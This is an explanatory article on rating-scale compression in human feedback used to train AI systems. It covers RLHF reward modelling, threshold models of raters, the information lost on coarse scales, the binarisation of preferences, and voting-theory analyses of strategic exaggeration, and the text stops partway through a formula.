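# Rating-scale compression in human feedback on AI outputs

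## What graded feedback on AI outputs is and how its scale can shrink

Rating-scale compression occurs when people use much less of a scale than is available, so they give the same grade to answers they judge differently. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots and other systems partly on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer may ask for a grade from 1 to 5, or for a verdict that one answer is "slightly better" than another, hoping to learn how good an answer is and not only whether it passes. If people use only one or two of the five grades, the data do not contain that detail.

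The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on programs that summarise text, and from about 2022 on general-purpose assistants.

### From a judgement to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, collected prompts, many of them from customers using an earlier version of InstructGPT, and had models write several answers to each prompt. A contractor then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine gives 36.

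The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors had ranked higher. It gives each answer to a prompt a single number as its score. In the last step, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards answers with high scores. Nobody graded these answers by hand, so the contractors' rankings influenced the language model only through the reward model's scores.

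The link between the pairs and the number is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their two scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

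The formula uses only which response in each pair won, not how much better it was. The scores can still reflect strength of preference when many people judge the same pair, because a 95 to 5 split produces a larger gap in scores than a 60 to 40 split. But many pairs have only one judge, and *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the reward model then has to infer strength by generalising from other comparisons. The obvious alternative is to ask people to grade the strength directly.

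### The forms of question

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives examples of most of the questions in use:

- Thumbs up or down. A user reads a chatbot's answer and clicks one of two icons beneath it.
- A rating. "How good is this answer, from 1 to 5?" Some teams use 1 to 7, as OpenAI did when its contractors judged the overall quality of InstructGPT's answers.
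- A slider. The rater drags a marker between 0 for useless and 100 for perfect, and stops at 73.
- A choice between two outputs. "Which is better, A or B?" Some interfaces add a button for a tie.
- A graded preference. The rater picks from "A much better", "A better", "tie", "B better" and "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight positions and no tie, which forces the rater to lean one way.

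A rating and a graded preference can look identical in a data file, since both are a single digit. But a person giving a rating judges one answer against a standard they have to keep in mind, while a person giving a graded preference judges two answers against each other.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected 1–7 ratings and separate direct choices for the same answers, then converted the ratings into choices by checking which answer scored higher. In 500 comparisons by people, the converted ratings and the direct choices disagreed 58% of the time. That figure includes pairs with tied ratings. If an annotator gives two answers a 7 but picks one of them in a direct choice, the pair counts as a disagreement, so compression may explain some of the conflict. Bansal and colleagues also found that people saw the answers in conflicting pairs as closer in quality.

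### Latent quality and thresholds

Statistical models of grading usually assume that a rater first forms a judgement somewhere on a continuous line, then reports the grade whose range contains it. The unobserved judgement is called the latent quality, and the points that separate adjacent grades are called thresholds. A five-grade scale has four thresholds.

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same answer and both place it at 5 on a line from 0 to 10. Ana moves up a grade at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so she gives it a 3. Ben awards his top grade to anything above 2, so he gives it a 5. They do not disagree about the answer at all. Add two more raters and four more answers, and let everyone agree that the five answers lie at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

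| Rater | Thresholds | Grades for the five answers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | full use of the scale |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | ceiling compression |
| Carla | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | endpoint collapse |
| Dev | 0.5, 1.5, 8.5, 9.5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | clustering in the middle |

Ben, Carla and Dev each lose different distinctions. Carla can still separate bad answers from decent ones. Ben can separate only the very worst answers from the rest, and Dev can separate only the extremes from everything else.

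Rounding to favoured numbers is a milder habit that occurs on long scales. A rater with a slider might judge an answer to be worth 73 but report 70 or 75. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, suggest that people given a hundred-point scale might answer only in fives or tens, though they did not test this. A rater who answers in tens still has eleven grades to work with, more than twice as many as Ana, even though the spikes and gaps in the resulting histogram look alarming.

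A statistician can easily correct for a rater who is merely strict. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a 2026 analysis of people and AI systems grading summaries, gives every rater one number for severity, which moves all the thresholds up or down together. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to ratings of hate speech. If Ben's thresholds were just Ana's lowered by two points, one subtraction would correct his scores. Carla's scores are harder to correct because her thresholds are spaced differently, which a single severity number cannot describe. No correction of any kind can separate her three 5s.

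When a judge leaves grades unused, some of the thresholds between grades also cannot be estimated. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges grade the same samples, one using all five grades and the other only 3, 4 and 5. The first judge's grades yield estimates of four thresholds and the second's of only two, so it is unknown where the second judge would have drawn the line between a 1 and a 2.

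Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, show that even badly calibrated scores contain more information than a ranking, provided that a reviewer who sees any difference in quality reports different scores. They consider two reviewers who each score one paper, with unknown and arbitrarily distorted personal scales. For example, one reviewer may never go below 0.6 and the other never above 0.4. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts near one half and rises with the gap between the scores, and they prove that it beats a coin toss for every possible pair of distortions. Compression violates the condition on reviewers' scores. When both papers get a 5, the gap is zero and the rule chooses between them at random.

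Averaging grades also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy" almost never settle which of two groups is happier on average, because nobody knows the distances between the categories. The same problem applies to AI outputs. If one system earns only 3s and another earns equal numbers of 2s and 5s, the second has the higher average grade, but its average quality is lower if the gap in quality between a 2 and a 3 is larger than the gap between a 3 and a 5. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that such reversals can occur only if something affects happiness differently at different levels of happiness, and they offer a test for when that can happen. The objection is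 therefore a reason to check comparisons of averages rather than to abandon grades.

### Causes, and why a histogram cannot separate them

The same pile of 5s can have at least five origins.

Raters have a reason to exaggerate strategically only if they care about the result. A rater who wants answer A to win, and who expects the scores to be averaged, helps A more by giving it a 5 and the other answer a 1 than by giving honest scores of 4 and 3. Voters have the same incentive in score voting, where they grade every candidate and the highest total wins, and *range voting harmful* (2024) argues that some ways of using the scale carry more weight than others. A contractor paid by the task probably does not care which answer wins, but a user who wants to change how a chatbot behaves might.

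Low-effort rating happens when a rater just wants to finish, so they give an easy, acceptable grade and move on. Response style is a stable habit of using a scale in a particular way, so a person who rates restaurants at 1 or 5 also rates chatbots at 1 or 5. Social pressure arises when other people might see the grade or be hurt by it, and it usually raises grades.

The remaining cause is that some outputs really are either good or bad, which is not the rater's fault. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot study of several ways to judge whether a reply in a dialogue was reasonable. Annotators tended to see a reply as making sense or not, and struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. The researchers settled on a two-way question, and the pilot suggests that this lost very little information.

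A histogram counts how many answers received each grade. Under the threshold account, that count depends on the positions of both the answers and the thresholds, and a histogram alone cannot determine both. If 90% of grades are 5s, perhaps nine in ten answers were excellent, or perhaps the answers were of every quality and the raters put their top threshold just above the worst tenth. Pooling grades across raters makes the histogram harder to interpret, because spikes at 1 and 5 may come from raters like Carla or from a mixture of people who give everything a 5 and people who give everything a 1, none of whom sorts good answers from bad.

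Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, used a 1–5 scale to grade questions that reviewers and AI systems had asked about scientific papers. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the grades were a 1 or a 5. The researchers did the grading themselves, so carelessness is less likely than it would be with hired crowds. But one criterion, whether a question rests on specific content in the paper, is already close to yes-or-no. Rater habit would produce this distribution, and so would questions that really fall into two groups. The team switched to 0 and 1, which is sensible if the questions do fall into two groups but loses real distinctions between them if the cause was habit.

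Distinguishing the causes requires more ratings from the same raters or of the same outputs. A rater's response style should also appear when that person rates other material. Raters should exaggerate less when their grades no longer affect anything, and social pressure should have less effect when nobody can trace a grade to its rater. If the outputs really fall into two groups, different raters should agree on which group each output belongs to and have trouble ranking outputs within a group.

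To detect low effort, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes having people repeatedly rate clear cases, such as answers that are obviously wrong or off-topic. On a 100-point scale, it treats a difference of up to 15 points between a person's two ratings as consistent and one above 30 as inconsistent. Consistency alone is not enough, because someone who clicks 100 every time is perfectly consistent. That rater can be identified by the 100 they give to an answer that any attentive reader would reject.

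### Compression by raters and binarisation by developers

Grades can also be lost after raters have given them. Kagrecha and colleagues reviewed five open RLHF projects published between 2020 and 2024, including Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. All five collected preferences on scales finer than a binary choice, but the training formulas they describe kept only the direction of each preference, in some cases treating ties separately. This reduction of grades to two classes by whoever processes the data is called binarisation. Lambert likewise notes that the eight positions in Anthropic's interface were reduced to a binary signal.

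*ResponseRank* describes the practice differently, saying that standard RLHF typically collects only binary preferences in the first place. For the five projects that Kagrecha and colleagues name, their more specific account is the better guide. The question is open for the newest commercial systems because, as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it.

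Binarisation discards the label "slightly better" and often ties as well. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* aims to avoid this loss. Binarisation can also hide conflict. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, 60% of a population approves of an abortion policy and 60% approves of a traffic policy. On a finer scale, the answers about abortion might sit at the two extremes and those about traffic near the middle. Some developers try to preserve the strength of preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists several such attempts, including one for Llama 2 that required a wider gap in scores for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". The paper proposes learning the thresholds from the data instead.

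A developer who has kept the original grades can reverse binarisation by retraining with a different formula, but nobody can recover a distinction that the rater never recorded. A binary training set is not evidence that raters compressed their grades, because the developer may have binarised them afterwards. Even when an interface offers a nine-point scale, raters may use only some of the points.

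### The claim under examination

Rating-scale compression is the claim that people's grades of AI outputs cluster towards approval, so a scale of five, seven or a hundred points ends up conveying little more than yes or no.

Evidence of scale compression would have to come from individual raters, not just from pooled counts. It would show that most raters stay at one or both ends of the scale, but can still tell apart answers they graded the same when choosing between them directly. A further sign would be that reducing the grades to two classes barely worsens predictions of later judgements.

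It would be evidence against the claim if people regularly used the middle grades and those grades were meaningful. Other raters comparing answers directly should then prefer answers graded 4 to answers graded 3, and raters should agree more on pairs marked "much better" than on pairs marked "slightly better". A histogram with every bar filled is not enough, because random clicking also fills every bar. A two-humped histogram doesn't support the claim if the outputs themselves were of two kinds, because the raters then had no further distinctions to report.

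"Approval" may also overstate what some of the data contain. A rater who gives fifty of a hundred answers a 1 and the other fifty a 5 clearly separates approvals from rejections, but a rater who gives 95 of them a 5 provides much less information. This kind of ceiling compression is not rare. About 80% of the 1–7 ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above 4, with many 7s from the human raters, and the AI judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) mostly gave scores between 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale.

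## Measuring the information lost when raters use few grades

The amount of information lost on a compressed scale depends on what the grades are used for. A developer may want an exact figure for the quality of one answer, or may only need to know which of two answers is better.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how hard a grade is to predict before anyone has seen it. If a rater gives grade $k$ with probability $p_k$, the entropy of the grade $G$, in bits, is

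$$H(G) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A rater who uses five grades equally often produces 2.32 bits of information per rating. Using two grades equally often produces 1 bit, a 90/10 split between two grades produces 0.47, and always giving a 5 produces none.

High entropy doesn't prove that a rater is useful, because random clicks on five buttons also produce 2.32 bits. Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the part of the entropy that has nothing to do with the quality $Q$ of the answer:

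$$I(Q;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid Q)$$

Here $H(G \mid Q)$ is the entropy that remains in the grade once the answer's quality is known. Knowing the quality does not help predict a random click, so all 2.32 bits remain and the mutual information is zero. Suppose instead that half the answers are good and half are bad, and a careful rater gives thumbs up to the good ones and thumbs down to the bad ones. These grades have an entropy of only 1 bit, but all of it is information about quality. If the rater misgrades one in ten of the good answers and one in ten of the bad ones, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits.

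The four raters in the earlier table made no random errors, so for them entropy and mutual information are the same. A grade from Ana conveys 2.32 bits about which of the five answers it belongs to, compared with 1.37 for Dev, 0.97 for Carla and 0.72 for Ben. Dev's grades convey more than Carla's because he sorts the answers into three groups and she sorts them into two, even though his cluster of 3s looks worse than her use of both ends of the scale.

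Bits are awkward for planning, though. A developer with noisy raters would rather know how many extra ratings make up for a coarse scale.

### Many ratings of one output

Suppose many people rate the same answer, and each person's judgement is the latent quality $\mu$ plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people report their judgements unrounded, the average of $n$ ratings typically misses $\mu$ by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If they instead click thumbs up whenever their judgement exceeds a threshold $t$, an analyst who knows $t$ and $\sigma$ can still estimate $\mu$ from the share of thumbs up, but less precisely.

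Fisher information puts a number on that precision. In large samples, it is one over the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimate of $\mu$ can reach. An unrounded rating carries $1/\sigma^2$. For a click, let $z = (t-\mu)/\sigma$ be the distance from the quality to the threshold, $p$ the chance of a thumbs up, and $\varphi$ the height of the standard bell curve. If $\mu$ rises slightly, $p$ rises at the rate $\varphi(z)/\sigma$. A single click has variance $p(1-p)$. The Fisher information in a yes-or-no outcome is the squared rate divided by the variance, and dividing that by $1/\sigma^2$ gives the share of the information that a click keeps:

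$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If the threshold equals the answer's quality, half the clicks are thumbs up, so $p(1-p)$ is $1/4$. The squared height of the curve is $1/(2\pi)$, and the share of information kept is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. If nine clicks in ten are thumbs up, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the quality. The height of the curve is then 0.1755, and the share falls to $0.1755^2/0.09$, or 34%.

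With more than two grades, each grade contributes the squared rate of change of its probability, divided by that probability. The sum of these contributions is the information kept. As a share of the original information, it equals one minus the mean squared error, in units of $\sigma^2$, from replacing each judgement with the average of all judgements that receive the same grade.

In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) calculated the smallest possible error when converting a continuous signal into a few digital levels. For a normally distributed signal, the error is 0.3634 with two levels, 0.1902 with three, 0.1175 with four, 0.0799 with five and 0.0440 with seven. Cox (1957) had posed the statistical version of the problem, which Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, describe as the relative amount of information retained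 after grouping the normal curve. Subtracting Max's errors from one gives the figures for well-placed grades in this table.

| Grades in use | Information kept | Ratings that match 100 unrounded ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two, split 50/50 | 64% | 157 |
| Two, split 90/10 | 34% | 292 |
| Three, well placed | 81% | 123 |
| Four, well placed | 88% | 113 |
| Five, well placed | 92% | 109 |
| Seven, well placed | 96% | 105 |
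| Five, with 90% of ratings in the top grade | 36% | 281 |

Adding a third grade helps far more than adding any later one, and moving from five grades to seven saves only about four ratings in a hundred.

Thresholds can be well placed without being exactly optimal. Max's best thresholds for five levels put about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of the ratings in each grade. When he required the levels to be equally spaced, the error rose only from 0.0799 to 0.0822. If raters use all five grades equally often, their ratings keep about 90% of the information, slightly less than with Max's thresholds, even though equal use maximizes entropy.

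Much more information is lost when raters crowd their grades at one end of the scale. The last row of the table describes raters who give the top grade nine times in ten and divide the rest evenly among the four lower grades. They use the whole scale, but they convey hardly more information than people with a thumbs-up button who press it nine times in ten. The figure would still be 36% even if these raters reported their exact, unrounded judgement every time it fell short of the top grade, because the missing detail is all in the judgements that receive the top grade.

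A threshold also works well only for outputs near it. A two-grade scale keeps 64% of the information about an answer whose quality is right at the threshold, but 44% if the answer is one standard deviation away and 27% at one and a half. Max's five-grade scale has four thresholds, and keeps about 84% even when its centre is one standard deviation from the answer's quality. For a batch of outputs of mixed quality, the advantage of five grades over two is therefore bigger than the difference between 92% and 64%.

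### One grade for each of many outputs

In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, the psychologist Cohen (1983) derived the two-grade formula from the correlation between two normally distributed measurements. He split one measurement in two, as researchers do when they turn a questionnaire score into "high" and "low". The split shrinks the correlation by a constant factor, and the formula above gives the square of that factor. A cut at the mean leaves 64% of the variance that one measurement explains in the other, and a cut one standard deviation from the mean leaves 44%.

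Cohen translated this into sample sizes. When the correlation is 0.30, splitting one measurement at its mean makes a study of 80 cases no more likely to detect the relationship than a study of 50 cases without the split. A study that needs 84 cases without the split needs 133 with it, an increase of 58%, which agrees with the 157 ratings in the table. Splitting both measurements at their means is equivalent to throwing away 60% of the cases. The same loss would apply to a developer who compares people's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an AI judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, if both are based on continuous judgements.

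Cohen argued that cutting a noisy scale in two keeps the existing noise and adds rounding error, so he called it a misconception that crude judgements justify using only two grades. He also objected to the "top box" practice in market research, where analysts separate the most favourable category from all the others. A developer who counts only 5s as successes does the same thing. Cohen conceded that real data are never exactly normal and that the true factors might be 1% to 15% higher than his, which would reduce the loss but not make it small.

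Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, tested how much the shape of the distribution matters. As a simple substitute for a regression line, they compared the average outcome for cases high on some variable with the average for cases low on it. For a normal distribution, comparing the top 27% with the bottom 27% was 81% as efficient as the full regression, which matches Max's figure for three levels. Comparing the top half with the bottom half was 63% as efficient. This two-way split was 75% as efficient when values were spread evenly over a range, and 49% as efficient for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal distribution.

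Long tails increase the information lost in that setting because the extreme values are real. When the extreme values come from raters' mistakes, long tails reduce the loss instead. An inattentive rater who gives a good answer 0 out of 100 lowers the average a lot, whereas the same mistake on a two-button scale adds only one thumbs down. With Laplace errors and a threshold at the true quality, clicks carry as much information as the best possible analysis could extract from the unrounded ratings, and they are twice as efficient as a plain average of those ratings. The 64% figure therefore depends on raters making errors of ordinary size, and a group with a few very careless raters might lose much less information by using thumbs up or down.

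### Ties and the order of outputs

For training, the order of two answers often matters more than their exact quality, and coarse grades lose this order by creating ties. If a share $p_k$ of all outputs receives grade $k$, two outputs picked at random have the same grade with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With an even split between two grades, this probability is $0.25 + 0.25$, or 50%. With a 90/10 split, it is $0.81 + 0.01$, or 82%. With five grades used equally, it is only 20%.

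A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs. If raters use only two grades, an even split puts 2,500 of those pairs in order and a 90/10 split puts 900 in order. If an InstructGPT contractor had given nine answers to one prompt a thumbs up or down instead of ranking them, a five-to-four split would have produced a winner in 20 of the 36 pairs, the most possible, and an eight-to-one split would have produced a winner in only eight.

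Ties also distort measures of agreement. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, calculated how sorting two normally distributed variables into categories changes the measured association between them. The variables could represent two raters' judgements of the same outputs, with a correlation of 0.5. Before sorting, the raters put two thirds of all pairs in the same order and one third in opposite orders, a difference of 0.333. If both raters split their judgements into two grades at the median, they agree on the order of 22% of pairs and disagree on 6%, which halves the difference to 0.166. At least one rater ties each remaining pair. If both split at the tenth percentile, the difference is 0.046.

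Leaving out ties makes raters appear to agree more than they do. Agresti's figures imply that, among pairs both raters separate, agreement is 67% with no rounding, 80% after the median split and 86% after the split at the tenth percentile, although the underlying judgements are the same in all three cases. The pairs that remain untied on a coarse scale tend to be the easy ones, so high agreement on untied pairs can be a sign of compression. Agresti also found that the efficiency of a test for any relationship between the variables depended strongly on the proportion of tied pairs.

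Graded preferences are much less vulnerable to this compression. If raters use only "A much better" and "B much better", every pair still has a winner, and the data lose only the strength of the preference, which the standard training formula ignores anyway. The two-grade formula gives the size of this loss when the latent quantity is the gap between the two answers and the threshold is zero. The loss is greatest for pairs with a clear winner. The direction of the preference keeps 64% of the information about the gap for a closely matched pair, but 34% for a pair where 90% of raters choose the same answer.

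This protection holds only when raters push graded preferences towards the ends of the scale. If they choose "tie" instead, their ratings also lose the direction of the preference.

### When averaging recovers a fine score

Many coarse ratings of the same answer can together give a fine-grained estimate of its quality. Suppose raters give a thumbs up when they judge an answer's quality to be above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. An answer of quality 6 then gets a thumbs up from 69% of raters, and an answer of quality 7 from 84%. An analyst who knows the threshold and the spread of the errors can estimate quality from those percentages. With 100 raters, the estimate for the first answer has a standard error of 0.26, compared with 0.20 for unrounded ratings.

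This stops working if raters make no errors. Both answers lie above 5, so every rater gives both a thumbs up, and a million more raters would not separate them. Up to a point, less precise raters are more useful here. For an answer one point above the threshold, raters whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 provide more than 60 times as much information per click as those with a standard deviation of 0.25. The more precise group would click thumbs down only about once in 30,000 ratings, so their clicks reveal little more than that the answer is above the threshold.

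Like rater errors, differences in strictness can make approval rates reflect finer differences in quality. If raters judge perfectly but their approval thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 60% of them approve an answer of quality 6 and 70% approve an answer of quality 7. This requires a similar mix of strict and lenient raters for each answer. Raters must also differ only in strictness, because an approval rate can hide real conflict, as in the abortion example from Kagrecha and colleagues.

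With one rater per output, the only data is a single yes or no, so there is no share to convert. Cohen's calculation shows how much information is lost by using few grades. Suppose quality varies across outputs as much as raters' errors vary. One unrounded rating per output then accounts for half of the variation in quality. A rating on five well-placed grades accounts for 46%, a thumbs up or down with an even split for 32%, and one with a 90/10 split for 17%.

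Collecting more outputs with one click each does not raise any of these percentages. It can still help a reward model, because the model generalises across similar outputs. How well this works depends on the model and the training formula, so the generalisation bounds in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* and Kagrecha and colleagues' methods for combining fine-grained ratings are relevant here.

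### The case for fewer grades

So far, every added grade has helped or at least done no harm. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, argue that fewer options can sometimes give a more accurate result. In their model, each person's true score for an item lies between 0 and 99. A coarse scale divides that range into equal intervals, and the analyst averages the grades and rescales the average to the full range. The error is the distance between the rescaled average and the average true score.

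The main example is an item with half its scores at 30 and half at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the true average is 45. With two grades, 0 and 1, the 30s become 0 and the 60s become 1. The average grade is 0.5, which converts to 50 on the original scale, an error of 5. With three grades, 0, 1 and 2, the boundaries are at 33 and 67, so the 30s still become 0 and the 60s still become 1. The average grade is still 0.5, but because the top grade is now 2, it converts to only 25, an error of 20.

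The arithmetic is right, but no information has been lost. Both scales separate the 30s from the 60s perfectly, and an analyst who knew what each grade stood for would recover 45 from either scale. The extra error comes entirely from assuming that a middle grade means a score of 50.

Ganzfried and Yusuf then simulated 100,000 items to see how often this happens. In their uniform model, which gives each of the 100 possible scores a random weight, two options beat three for 37% of items and beat ten for 8.3%. To imitate reviewers who avoid extreme scores, they also restricted a ten-option scale, numbered 0 to 9, to grades 3 through 7. Two options beat this restricted scale for 93% of items in the uniform model and 54% in a model with normally distributed scores.

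Much of the 93% figure comes from restricting the scale unevenly. A range from 3 to 7 removes three low grades but only two high ones, which raises the average of an evenly spread item by about 3.3 points. When Ganzfried and Yusuf used the symmetrical range from 3 to 6, two options won only 32% of the time. An upward shift that affects all items equally also leaves their order unchanged, so it would matter little to a developer comparing outputs.

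The test is also too easy to pass. In the uniform model the random weights nearly cancel out, and the true averages cluster around 49.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Someone who answered 49.5 every time without looking at the items would be off by 1.3 points on average. The two-option scale was off by 1.32 points, about the same as not rating the items at all, and the unrestricted ten-option scale was off by 0.19.

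On real ratings, longer scales mostly produced smaller errors. For 1,842 TripAdvisor hotels, which guests rate from 1 to 5, the average error in the overall rating fell from 1.04 with two options to 0.31 with three and 0.15 with four. Ganzfried and Yusuf also tried a conversion that sets each grade to the midpoint of its interval. With it, four options produced a smaller error than five for 1,007 of the hotels. The conversion must be at fault, because the original ratings already had five grades and leaving them unchanged loses nothing.

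Merging the grades in a finished dataset can never add information about quality, since an analyst with the original grades can always merge them later. Ganzfried and Yusuf do show that averages from a long scale can mislead when raters avoid part of it and the analyst takes the numbers at face value. They also suggest that people find it easier to choose from a few options, though their model leaves out effort. Experiments are needed to test whether having fewer grades changes how people answer, but the efficiency figures show how much time shorter scales would have to save. Clicks with an even split yield more information per hour than ratings on five well-placed grades only if each click takes less than about 69% as long as a rating. With a 90/10 split, the limit falls to 37%.

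## Voting theory: when exaggeration pays

Careless raters and strategic voters can produce the same extreme grades, but strategic voters choose them because they have the most effect on who wins. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) analyses score voting on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a voter might give four candidates 0, 1, 0.4 and 1. The highest total also wins in approval voting, but voters may use only 0 and 1. If every voter in a score election uses only those two grades, it becomes an approval election, however many grades the ballot offers.

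### Why the best grade is at one end

A single vote matters only when two candidates are so close that it decides between them. Let $U_X$ be the value a voter places on a win by candidate X, $v_X$ the grade the voter gives X, and $p_{XY}$ the likelihood of a near-tie for first place between X and Y. In a large election, the chance of deciding that tie in X's favour rises in proportion to $v_X - v_Y$, the lead that the vote gives X over Y. The voter's expected gain is then proportional to

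$$\sum_{\text{pairs } X,Y} p_{XY}\,(U_X - U_Y)\,(v_X - v_Y)$$

This sum is linear in each grade. Collecting the terms that contain $v_X$ gives X's grade the coefficient

$$\sum_{Y \neq X} p_{XY}\,(U_X - U_Y)$$

If the coefficient is positive, every increase in the grade helps by the same amount, so the voter should give the highest grade. If it is negative, the voter should give the lowest. A middle grade does as well as the highest or lowest only when the coefficient is exactly zero.

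Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. A's coefficient is always positive and C's is always negative, so the voter can give A a 1 and C a 0 without knowing anything about the race. B's best grade depends on the race, because a high grade helps B beat C but also helps B beat A. If all three ties are equally likely, B's coefficient is −4 + 6 = +2, and B should get a 1. If a tie between A and B is twice as likely as either of the others, the coefficient is −8 + 6 = −2, and B should get a 0. The table shows the expected gain in arbitrary units.

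| Grade for B | All ties equally likely | Tie between A and B twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |

The honest grade is never the best choice here, but it loses only 5% of the possible gain in one case and 7% in the other.

Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, describes a shortcut in which the voter gives the highest grade to every candidate whose value exceeds the expected value of the winner, $\bar{U}$, and the lowest grade to everyone else. He traces the idea to Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The shortcut assumes that the likelihood of a tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, $P_X$ and $P_Y$. X's coefficient then simplifies to $P_X(U_X - \bar{U})$. If all three candidates have equal chances, $\bar{U}$ is 5.33 and B is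 above it, so B gets the highest grade. If A and B have a 40% chance each and the third candidate has 20%, a tie between A and B is twice as likely as either of the other ties. $\bar{U}$ is then 6.4 and B is below it, so B gets the lowest grade.

A strategic voter's threshold therefore depends on the competition. The voter values B at 6 in both races but gives it a 1 in one and a 0 in the other. Such grades are harder to interpret than those of Carla, the rater in the earlier example who collapsed her ratings to the endpoints, because her thresholds stayed fixed.

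Strategic grades can even reverse a voter's true order of preference. Another page by Smith, *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, describes a voter who prefers both liberal candidates to both conservatives. The two liberals are running level, as are the two conservatives, but nobody knows which party is ahead. The only likely ties are within a party, so the best vote gives a 1 to the better candidate of each party and a 0 to the other. The voter's second choice, a liberal, therefore gets a 0, while the third choice, a conservative, gets a 1.

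Scoring a less-preferred candidate above a more-preferred one cannot help a voter when there are three or fewer candidates, or when the voter knows everyone else's totals. Smith simulated voters with random preferences who compared each candidate with the average of those more likely to win. About 3% of them misordered a pair when there were four candidates, and about 30% when there were ten.

### Large and small electorates

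In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier (2014) ask whether giving strategic voters more grades changes anything. They call a ballot extremal if it differs from abstaining and is not a mixture of other ballots. For example, (1, 0.6, 0) is a mixture because it adds the same amount to the totals as casting (1, 1, 0) with 60% probability and (1, 0, 0) with 40% probability would add on average. Removing all mixtures from the ballots allowed under score voting leaves the ballots of approval voting, whether there are three grades or a hundred.

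Núñez and Laslier prove that two voting rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same up to a change of scale. Their earlier working paper, *Overstating*, explains that equivalent rules have the same set of voting equilibria. The extra grades let honest voters express more, but strategic voters have no reason to use them.

The equivalence fails in small electorates, where one grade can be large compared with the gap between candidates' totals. In an example from Smith, a voter values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0. The voter knows that the other voters' totals for A, B and C are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but not which. A vote of (1, 0, 0) elects A in the first case but C in the second. A vote of (1, 1, 0) elects B in both. A vote of (1, 0.5, 0) elects A in the first case and B in the second, the best possible result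 in each. If the two cases are equally likely, the vote with the middle grade has an expected value of 7.5, compared with 5 for each of the extreme votes.

Any grade for B between 0.1 and 0.9 would work equally well here, so a middle grade does not show that the voter is honest. Another of Smith's examples has three voters, one with known grades and one with random grades. The third voter values the candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. Grading the middle candidate honestly gives an expected value of 0.8436, and the better of the two extreme grades gives 0.8359. The best grade Smith found is about 0.58, with an expected value of 0.8512. The voter again does better by grading strategically, but the resulting data would look like careful use of the scale.

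According to *Overstating*, voters no longer need to exaggerate when the electorate is small, but adding grades to the rating scale still does not significantly change which candidates can win.

### Raters who want an average to match their own view

Reviewers of a film are not choosing a winner. They may simply want the published average to reflect their own opinion, and that gives them a different reason to exaggerate. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, works out the best grade for a rater who knows what everyone else has reported. If there are $n$ raters and this one wants the average to be $r$, the ideal report is

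$$v = nr - \sum_{\text{others}} v_j$$

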